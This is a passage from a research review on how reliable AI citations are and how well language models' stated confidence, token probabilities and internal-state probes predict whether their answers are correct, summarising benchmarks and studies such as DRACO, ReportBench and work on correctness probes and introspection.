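Research agents search the web many times and write long reports with dozens of citations, so their citations are harder to check by hand. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether the links exist. They counted a link as fabricated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. By this measure, between 3 and 13 percent of the links from ten commercial systems were fabricated. (The paper calls these figures lower bounds, but a real page that nobody archived would also count as fabricated.)

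Research agents fabricated 10.7 percent of their links overall, compared with 4.8 percent for models with a simple search tool. The agents' overall figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links and fabricated 13.3 percent of its own. OpenAI's agent fabricated only 3.5 percent.

On a second set of questions, the model that gave more citations did not give more reliable ones. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, and 8.5 percent of them did not load, compared with 11 links and 4.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system that pads its answers with links might increase both its citation coverage and its number of dead links.

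Fabricated links are at least easy to find. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1 percent, although the tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

References to journal articles have similar problems. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked the model for evidence on orthopaedic treatments and received 2,736 references. About 7 percent were fabricated, and only 49 percent had every bibliographic detail right. The study did not test whether the articles supported the claims, so even an accurate reference could have been useless as evidence.

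### Citation support and accuracy in research agents

Rao and colleagues take their figures for how often cited pages support the statements from two benchmarks. In one, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model read each cited page and judged whether it supported the statement. Rao and colleagues report a range of 78 to 94 percent, but the full results run from 39 to 94 percent because some of Perplexity's search models did much worse. The four dedicated research agents scored between 78 and 90 percent. The benchmark also scores completeness, depth, following instructions and readability, but it does not measure whether the statements are true.

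*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, measures citation quality and factual accuracy. It has 100 research tasks, each with a list of criteria that experts helped write. On average, about 20 criteria per task concern facts the report must state correctly, and about five concern citations to primary documents. Each score in the table is the percentage of available points a system earned.

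| System | Factual accuracy | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.5) | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9 | 56.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9 | 51.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 42.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7 | 42.5 |

The best system reached about 65 percent for citations and 68 percent for facts. Scores depend heavily on the judge. The best system's overall score was 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 50.4 with GPT-5.2. The ranking of the top systems was the same with both judges, though Perplexity was testing its own product against competitors.

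The two columns rank the systems in the same order, except that the last two swap places. This is weak evidence that citations track accuracy, because a better system tends to do everything better. The same pattern would appear even if, within each system's output, the well-cited reports were no more accurate than the others. To decide whether to trust one answer, a user needs a comparison of reports from the same system.

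Other comparisons between systems show a looser connection between citations and accuracy. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked cited statements against their sources and used language models with web access to check whether uncited statements were true. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 45 percent of cited statements matched their source, but 98.5 percent of uncited ones were accurate. For OpenAI Deep Research, the figures were 79 and 96 percent. At least 82 percent of uncited statements were accurate for every system, so a missing citation is a poor sign of error. The benchmark did not check whether cited statements were true, so it can't show whether they were less accurate than uncited ones.

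*DREAM* (2026) tested three open research agents. Two rarely tied their claims to sources and scored near zero on citation integrity, but the third, built with LangChain's toolkit, had the lowest factuality score, 44.6. Tongyi Deep Research, one of the two that rarely cited sources, scored 55.1 for factuality and only 1.0 for citation integrity. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the share of responses with at least one link ranged from 85 to 98 percent across six models. This share had a rank correlation of .31 with accuracy, but six models are far too few to distinguish that from zero.

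Citation mistakes can also arise after a system has found good evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through open research systems in which several language models pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85 percent of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the model that assembles the report. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its notes did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving a citation out or relying on a note that had no source. A check of citation support would count all of these errors as failures, although the notes supported most of the claims.

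### Comparing one answer with another

No study seems to have tested whether, among one system's answers, those with higher citation coverage are more often right. Two studies from 2026 come close, but they measure citation support rather than coverage, and their results disagree.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,481 of the summaries that Google places above its search results for health questions. After correcting for their automatic checker's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of cited statements. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries against criteria that physicians had written, and the average accuracy score was 54.2 percent. Across questions, accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements.

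Measurement error may have hidden a weak relation. The checker agreed with people on 81 percent of a sample and was usually too strict when it disagreed. It could score only about half of the statements, partly because many had no citation. Any future test of coverage would also have to account for the question's risk level, since summaries with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6 percent) than for low-risk ones (6.4 percent).

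In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answered multiple-choice questions about skin diseases using a collection of clinical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When most of the physicians judged that at least one citation supported the system's answer, the answer was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise.

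These percentages imply an AUROC of about .70, at the lower end of the range that Yona and colleagues give for signals on factual questions. They also imply that 11 of the system's 24 wrong answers had a citation that seemed to support them, so checking support would have caught just over half of the errors.

The sources may explain much of the difference between these results. A false answer will usually lack support in a collection of careful textbooks and guidelines, but the open web often has a page that agrees with a false claim. The physicians may also have recognised the right answer and rated its citations more generously, although the researchers told them to judge support separately. A multiple-choice question also has a single answer to support, while Google's summaries contain several statements, only some of which affect whether the advice is sound.

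Even a citation to the wrong paper may reveal little about the rest of an answer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Across 879 answers, it found no detectable relation between whether an answer had such a citation and whether it met a requirement to be grounded in evidence. Of the answers that met the requirement despite a wrong citation, 73 percent also had a citation that supported the claim. The result doesn't show whether the answers were correct, because nobody yet knows the correct answers to these questions.

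### What a reader can do with a citation

The best argument for citations is that they let a reader check the answer. If a system reports 90 percent confidence that cars can travel to Norra in January, the traveller can only accept or reject the number. With a citation, the traveller can open the travel guide, see that it dates from 2015, and call the ferry company.

A citation added after the fact can be just as useful for checking a claim. If the ferry company's page lists the ferry's capacity as 40 cars, the traveller has good evidence, whether the model took the number from that page or from its training. Faithfulness matters more to a developer who wants to know whether the system is using its documents, because a system that answers from its training may keep giving an old answer after someone updates the page.

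Checking citations helps only if people do it, and Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely compare Google's summaries with their sources. But the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had to examine the citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 percent when they worked alone to 82.6 percent after they saw the system's answer and sources. No group saw the answers without the sources, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the citations.

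Citations also made some wrong answers more persuasive. In 48 cases, a physician first chose the right answer and the system then gave a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it.

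## How well do a model's internal states predict whether it will be right?

Similarity scores, distances and citation counts describe texts and don't measure what the answering model knows. Before the current wave of work on RAG, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tried to measure this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked models whether their own answers were true, and trained models to predict which questions they could answer.

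### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In the first method, the model answers a question, and a second prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability it gives to option A is called P(True). The probability of "yes" that Xiao and colleagues measured is a variant of P(True).

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty worked examples made it much better calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. In one illustration, the proposed answer for the third US president is James Monroe, but the five samples include Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe only once. Showing the samples helped less with code and mathematics, where the answers are long.

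For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above .5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But a model tends to write answers it rates as likely, including wrong ones, so it is not ideal for judging its own answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.

### Training the model to predict what it knows

The second method estimates the model's chance of being right before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues call this estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the target, so a question the model got right 20 times had a target of about .67. They added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the target from the question.

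When the model was trained only on trivia, P(IK) had an AUROC of .864 on new trivia questions and .928 on simple arithmetic, but only .687 on programming tasks, .624 on GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and .606 on LAMBADA (story completion). Training it on the other tasks too, but not on GSM8K, raised the AUROC on GSM8K to .752. Calibration on new tasks was often poor. On LAMBADA, for example, the trivia-trained model gave low estimates to nearly every question.

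P(IK) also responded to documents, although the training questions had none. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18 percent to 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Relevant articles also raised the average for trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones. This suggests that a model could estimate whether it can answer correctly using documents, as well as whether it can answer from memory. But the articles were relevant, so the test doesn't show how P(IK) would respond to a false passage like the ones Setiawan wrote. Tests with hints for mathematical problems give some indication, because hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower estimates than good hints but still partly fooled the model.

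### How to build a correctness probe

Unlike training for P(IK), training a probe leaves the model unchanged. Researchers record the model's activations at the end of each question, label the question by whether the model then answered it correctly, and train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations. Then they test the classifier on questions it wasn't trained on.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple classifier. They averaged the activations for the questions that the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference:

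$$\mathbf{w}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{right}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The score of a new question with activations **h** is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint **μ** between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{h})=\frac{(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|}$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, with averages of (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction from the wrong average to the right one is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). Measured from the midpoint along this direction, a new question at (4, 4) scores 8.5/5, or 1.7, which is on the side of the right answers. One at (2, 2) scores −1.1, which is on the side of the wrong ones.

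A more flexible classifier might predict better, but the researchers chose a simple method because they wanted to know how the model represents the information. If a single direction separates the two groups, later layers could plausibly use it too.

The study covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Activations from early layers predicted little, and predictions stopped improving around the middle of the network. About 160 labelled trivia questions were enough to train a fairly reliable probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

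### From trivia to other subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with each model's stated confidence and with an outside classifier. They trained both the probe and the classifier only on trivia, using the same record of right and wrong answers, but the classifier's input was an OpenAI embedding of the question instead of the model's activations. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, with the probe's lowest and highest values in brackets.

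| Test questions | Probe | Outside classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | .78 (.73–.83) | .81 | .57 |
| Birth years of notable people | .75 (.68–.83) | .66 | .58 |
| Countries of cities | .84 (.73–.88) | .68 | .63 |
| Simple arithmetic | .83 (.78–.86) | .44 | .61 |
| Olympic gold medals | .66 (.59–.77) | .61 | .55 |
| GSM8K word problems | .56 (.50–.60) | .57 | .54 |

On trivia, the outside classifier did slightly better than the probe. A version based on decision trees did better still, with an average of .86, so on familiar questions the text alone predicted a model's errors better than the probe did. This comparison does not show how much of the probe's own score comes from clues in the question.

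The probe's advantage was on new subjects. On birth years, cities, arithmetic and medals, it beat both alternatives in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions were arithmetic with Llama 3.3 70B, where stated confidence did better than the probe (.913 to .835), and medals with Qwen 2.5 7B, where the outside classifier did (.622 to .586). The decision trees, which were best on trivia, did worse than the simpler outside classifier on most of the new subjects.

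These results are much better than those of the top retrieval score, but stated confidence was a weak baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did no better than chance on any of the four sets of factual questions. The study did not compare the probe with the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which are available without looking inside the model and might have predicted better.

Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format, and these questions had the lowest probe scores. This is partly because the training counted such replies as wrong, but ordinary wrong answers had the same label and their scores were not as low. On birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, so a high score seems to go with familiar subjects. However, a wrong year for A. A. Milne also had a high score.

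### Why the probe failed on word problems

The probe failed on GSM8K's multi-step problems, not on arithmetic in general, since it did well on simple sums. The models solved only 10.7 to 44.3 percent of these multi-step problems, which suggests that they mostly answered without writing out the steps.

The activations still contained some information about success on GSM8K. Probes trained on GSM8K classified 65 to 67 percent of its cases correctly, compared with about 50 percent for probes trained on trivia. These percentages appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight. The direction that predicts success on trivia therefore seems to differ from the one that predicts success on word problems, so a developer would need labelled examples of each kind of task.

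Training on the task itself worked well for programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of .881 on 444 tasks. Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, and description length alone gave an AUROC of .657. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still reached .842. The study tested only one model, and task descriptions may contain clues other than length.

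By contrast, Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that probes trained to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would choose a wrong answer on multiple-choice tests had near-random accuracy. The model wrote an explanation before choosing, and a probe on the question could predict better than chance which option it would choose. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can find only what the model represents, and a model that doesn't know the answer may have no sign that its choice is wrong.

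That explanation does not hold in general, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict errors on several kinds of open-ended question. Much of the difference may come from the question format. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question will still guess correctly a quarter of the time, and no probe can predict a lucky guess. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason. The written explanation may also matter, since Ashok and May's probes were generally less accurate when the model wrote more before answering.

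### A model that always answered yes

A probe that predicts errors well may seem to reveal knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested how much of this knowledge is hidden. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from 600 sets of logical premises. Each set appeared twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with a conclusion edited to be invalid. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time.

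A probe on the same model separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of .964. The premises came from 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data. Because the model always answered yes, detecting a valid conclusion was the same as detecting a right answer.

But most of this information was also in the model's output. A language model calculates each token's probability from a raw score called a logit. Villuri and colleagues subtracted one logit from the other:

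$$m=\text{logit}(\text{YES})-\text{logit}(\text{NO})$$

When the model chooses between the two words, it answers "yes" if this margin is above zero. The margin was above zero in every case but usually larger for valid conclusions, and its AUROC was .887. Suppose two valid conclusions had margins of 3.4 and 3.1, and two invalid ones had 2.7 and 2.4. The model would answer "yes" to all four, even though both valid conclusions have larger margins than the invalid ones. Moving the threshold from zero to 2.9 would correct both errors.

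The researchers fitted a single threshold on the margin, about 2.93, using 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent without any access to the activations. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, because they moved the average margin close to zero while largely preserving the order of the cases.

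To test this explanation more widely, the researchers tried 120 configurations across five models, varying the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options. In the 90 configurations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from zero, with a rank correlation of −.93. The other 30 used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that didn't. In one of these, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of .03, which means it ranked the conclusions in almost exactly the reverse order. The model had apparently judged the conclusions well but swapped the symbols, an error that changing the threshold could not correct.

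### How much remains hidden?

The margin did not recover everything, but the remainder shrank in larger models.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the output margin | .887 | .979 | .980 |
| AUROC of the probe | .964 | .989 | .989 |
| Difference in AUROC | .076 | .010 | .008 |

The margin's improvement over chance was 83 percent of the probe's in the smallest model and 98 percent in the largest. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote worse answers than the 4-billion-parameter one, mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". When the researchers used the margin with a fitted threshold instead of the written reply, accuracy was 94.2 percent.

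The small remaining difference was still useful in some cases. The 4-billion-parameter model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63 percent of them. The difference was also larger when the smallest model had to work out where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid, a task it could only partly do. There the margin reached .587 and the probe .704. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, so a probe cannot recover an answer the model never works out.

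The logic task is unusually clean, so we can't assume its figures are typical of ordinary questions. Part of the probe's success came from the conclusions themselves, since a probe still reached .817 without the premises. When the researchers had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe on the 4-billion-parameter model (.947 against .818). These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize as wrong.

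Studies of other tasks also find that probes usually add little to a good measure of the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers, and the text of the question and answer into one predictor. Adding internal states raised its AUROC by about .004 when two models had to recall the codes of known computer attacks and weaknesses. On multiple-choice questions about computer security, adding them for Llama 3.1 8B raised AUROC by .039 over output measures that included the full response. The gain on codes was small partly because there was little room for improvement. For the Qwen model, the code itself already predicted invented answers with an AUROC of .983.

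Some studies report larger advantages for internal states but compare them with only one output measure. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that a direction calculated from 50 examples detected wrong answers with an AUROC of .693, against .578 for the answer's log-probability. An October 2026 version is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the researchers seem to have become more cautious about such claims.

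The advantage may also depend on the model. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained equally simple classifiers on output confidence and on activations from the end of the question.

| Model | AUROC from output confidence | AUROC from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .82 | .64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | .80 | .59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .77 | .80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .84 | .88 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | .64 | .86 |

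The activations did worse in the two smallest models and better in the other three, the opposite of the trend Villuri and colleagues found. One possible reason is that these questions were open-ended, so the probability of an answer also depended on its wording. But each test had only about 75 answerable questions, and the two confidence intervals are clearly separate only for the 14-billion-parameter model.

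Reading the activations later may help when a model reasons before it answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that runs its text through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning that did not yet state an answer, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of .758, compared with .515 for simple features of the text. But a language model trained to read the visible text did better than those simple features, and across questions the probe did not beat every text-only method.

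### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain information a classifier can use to predict whether an answer will be right. The model itself may not use that information, since the classifier is separate from the model and may find a pattern that has no effect on what the model writes. To show that a model uses its confidence, for instance to decide when to decline, researchers must change the internal signal and measure the effect on the answer.

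The probe may also predict something narrower than its name suggests. Wagner trained one to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as questions philosophers still dispute. It did this with an AUROC of at least .97 in every model, but it gave nearly the same scores to questions the models answered correctly as to those they got wrong. A system that used it to detect ordinary mistakes would miss most of them.

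A probe that ranks questions well still needs a threshold to classify them, and a threshold set on one subject may not work on another. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of .840 on questions about which country a city is in. But it classified 50 percent of cases correctly, no better than chance, with the threshold that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had set on trivia. A probe trained on the city questions classified 77 percent correctly. The trivia probe's scores had evidently shifted as a group on the new subject, much as cosine scores shift from one question to another.

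To correct for this, a developer needs questions from the new subject with checked answers. Hundreds may be enough, but they are hard to collect where experts disagree or the right answer keeps changing. The developer also needs access to the model's activations, which in practice requires open weights or the cooperation of the company that runs the model. P(True) and a fitted output threshold need only token probabilities, and stated confidence needs only the model's reply.

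## How much of this signal is about the model and how much about the question?

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything about what the model knows. Suppose a model is strong in science and weak in history. A classifier that only recognises the subject of a question will predict many of the model's errors, but it will also predict an error on a question about Abraham Lincoln, even if the model knows a lot about him. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, use this example to separate information in the activations about the model, such as whether it holds a particular fact, from question-side information, which is what the question alone reveals about its difficulty, such as its topic or format.

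Probes may depend heavily on information about the question rather than the model. On trivia, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a classifier using only an embedding of the question did slightly better than their probe.

### Three shortcuts

Seo and colleagues looked for features of popular question sets that let a classifier predict a model's errors without information about what the model knows. One such feature is an incomplete answer key. ParaRel, a set of factual questions built from templates, includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. Its answer key lists only "physics", although Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" gets no credit. If this happens often, a classifier can learn to predict an error for any question about someone's field of work.

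A question's topic is another shortcut. On ParaRel, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was close to 0 or 100 percent in many topics, so recognising the topic was often enough to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

Question format has a similar effect, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. On Mintaka, a set of questions written by crowd workers, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73 percent of yes-or-no questions but 40 percent of those with a numerical answer.

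Some tests of self-knowledge measure only information about the question. In the SelfAware dataset, models must separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is the same for every model, regardless of the model's knowledge. Sorting such questions takes reading comprehension, which may explain why Wagner's probe separated unanswerable questions so well but missed ordinary mistakes.

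### Subtracting what the question reveals

Nobody can list every shortcut by hand, so Seo and colleagues estimated their combined effect. They trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. One was a probe, a three-layer network that used Llama's activations at the point where the answer begins. The other used an embedding of the question from Sentence-BERT, an encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. Such a small encoder holds few facts and has no access to Llama's activations, so the researchers treated its AUROC as the effect of the question alone and subtracted it:

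$$\text{model-side part}\approx\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{activations})-\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{question embedding})$$

Scores are AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance. On ParaRel, the probe scored 88.76 and the question embedding 82.61, a gap of 6.15 points. With the questions split so that no topic appeared in both the training and the test data, the probe fell to 70.34 and the embedding to 57.55, a gap of 12.79 points.

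| Test set | Probe | Question embedding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel, topics separated | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Mintaka | 77.09 | 66.67 | 10.42 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions, topics separated | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 |
| HotpotQA | 80.58 | 68.37 | 12.21 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 73.17 | 55.37 | 17.80 |
| Explain | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
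| Explain, topics separated | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

The paper reports a difference of 8.54 for the original Mintaka, which does not match its AUROCs. It also gives 70.14 elsewhere for the question embedding on HotpotQA, which would reduce the HotpotQA difference to 10.44. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the differences ranged from about 4 to 16 points.

In the four original test sets, the question embedding alone achieved between 56 and 84 percent of the probe's improvement over chance. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. Three of the four sets fit this conclusion. The exception is Explain, where the model has to write a long explanation of a named person, place or work, and separating the topics cut the difference by more than half.

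### What the embedding's success means

If an outside embedding can reproduce more than half of what looks like self-knowledge, the problem lies with the test sets. The result does not show that embeddings are a good substitute for self-knowledge, and it does not support using retrievers' similarity scores as one. The classifier used the whole embedding and was trained on thousands of questions (5,575 for ParaRel) labelled by whether Llama answered them correctly. A retriever reduces the embedding to a single cosine with a passage and has no such labels. Even with them, the classifier was not far above chance on new topics in ParaRel.

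The embedding classifier's results are also not purely about the question, because its labels come from Llama's record. That record shows which subjects Llama is weak in, and another model's record would have produced a different classifier. The subtraction therefore measures how much Llama's activations add to what an outsider could predict from Llama's past results, which does not quite separate facts about Llama from facts about the question.

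### Do the two parts add up?

The subtraction also assumes that AUROC is a sum of two parts, which cannot be right in general. Suppose that a question-side score and an unrelated model-side score each have an AUROC of .80, or 30 points above chance. If these improvements added up, the two scores together would reach 1.10, but the maximum is 1. A more realistic rule applies if both scores follow bell curves of equal spread and are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. The best combination then satisfies

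$$z_{\text{combined}}^2=z_{\text{question}}^2+z_{\text{model}}^2$$

where *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share of the curve equal to the AUROC below it. The two scores together would have an AUROC of .88. Subtraction would credit the model-side score with only 8 points, although it would be 30 points above chance by itself.

On ParaRel, this rule implies that the model-side information alone would have an AUROC of about .78 in the original test and .69 with topics separated. That is a decrease, whereas subtraction showed the model-side part doubling. The rule's assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, so its figures are no better established than the subtraction's. Still, a larger difference after the shortcuts are removed is not good evidence that the probe now uses more model-side information.

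The size of the remainder also depends on how good the outside predictor is. The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* beat simple features of the visible text by .243 in AUROC, but a classifier based on word frequencies by only .118. An encoder larger than Sentence-BERT might likewise detect difficulties that Sentence-BERT missed, and some of the "model-side" points would then turn out to be about the question.

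The method could also err in the other direction, because even a small encoder may represent how well known a subject is. Language models are more likely to know facts about famous people, so an embedding that places Lincoln near other famous names could help predict what Llama knows. The method would subtract this as question-side information, even though Lincoln's fame is part of the reason Llama knows the answer.

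Ashuach and colleagues tested how much the names in a question matter by reducing each question to "This text discusses" followed by a list of its names and nouns. They then trained a probe on the model's activations for this text. The new probe kept 54 percent of the original probe's improvement over chance on Mintaka, 75 percent on TriviaQA and 74 percent on HotpotQA. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell to about chance, since words like "savings account" reveal little about how hard the sum is. Much of what a probe detects on factual questions therefore seems to be familiarity with the subject. But the activations came from the same model that answered the questions, so the test cannot distinguish that model's familiarity with a subject from the subject's general fame.

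### Does success on new subjects settle the matter?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a probe's success on subjects absent from its training as evidence that the model has information about itself, because question features that predict right answers in one set of questions are unlikely to do so in a very different set. The trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did well by this standard on most new subjects.

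If the signal transfers to another dataset, that rules out the crudest shortcuts, such as a list of topics the model is bad at. The signal could still reflect how famous a question's subject is, since fame makes questions easier in almost any factual dataset. A failure to transfer doesn't show that the signal is only about the question, because a model may represent its chances on trivia and on word problems in different ways, both specific to that model.

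Xiao and colleagues trained a language model on the past results of eight models to predict which of their answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, were correct. For the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, this predictor reached an AUROC of .890, compared with .857 for one trained on that model's results alone. Such predictors transferred better to new models than to new datasets, as we would expect if they mostly learn which questions and answers tend to be wrong, whichever model is answering.

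### A stricter standard

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to compare a model with another model that predicts the same thing. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report the fact and an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. Binder and colleagues define the observer as a stronger language model that has the first model's training data.

They tested this with questions about hypothetical behaviour. For example, a model might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask it for the second character of its response to that phrase, and the right answer would be "u". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on many questions about its own behaviour, trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, and tested both on new kinds of task. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o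 predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time, so the advantage does not come from one model being better at prediction.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about how it would behave. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent.

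The advantage disappeared on a task closer to practical use, predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user questioned it. Llama was correct 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was correct 76.5 percent of the time. Models also failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

These results fit the mechanism that Binder and colleagues propose, in which the model internally works out its short answer and then identifies a property of it. This mechanism would be much less useful for judging whether the answer is correct. A model that works out that it would answer "Fuji" can find the second letter from that word alone, but whether the answer is true depends on facts outside the model. At best, the model could report how strongly it favours the answer.

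### Is the other model similar enough?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two are so different. They compared 21 open models, including pairs that differed only in the random starting point of their training. If privileged access exists, a model should predict itself better than even a nearly identical model can.

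The test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured which sentence a model gave a higher probability and by how much, then asked the model directly which sentence was better. For every pair of models A and B, they calculated how well A's replies matched B's probabilities. The match was closer when A and B were more similar, but there was no additional benefit when they were the same model. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded .25. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, had the same result.

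The two studies are less contradictory than they appear. Binder and colleagues trained their models to report on themselves, whereas Song and colleagues gave theirs no such training. A model might have usable information about itself that its untrained replies do not express. Grammar is also an area in which good models mostly agree, which leaves little for privileged access to reveal. (Song and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by concentrating on sentences that divided the models and by including nonsense text.)

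Their control matters more for scientific claims about introspection than for a developer. Even if a near-twin could predict a model's errors equally well, the prediction would still depend on what the model knows and would change if the developer switched to a model with different knowledge, as a replacement for self-knowledge must.

### Can models report what they have in memory?

Two studies from 2026 raise further doubts about models' reports on their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which a prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. The original researchers used the model's activations to measure how strongly it held each belief, sorted the results into three levels, and found that models could predict the level from examples. A RAG system needs a similar ability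 when a passage conflicts with the model's memory.

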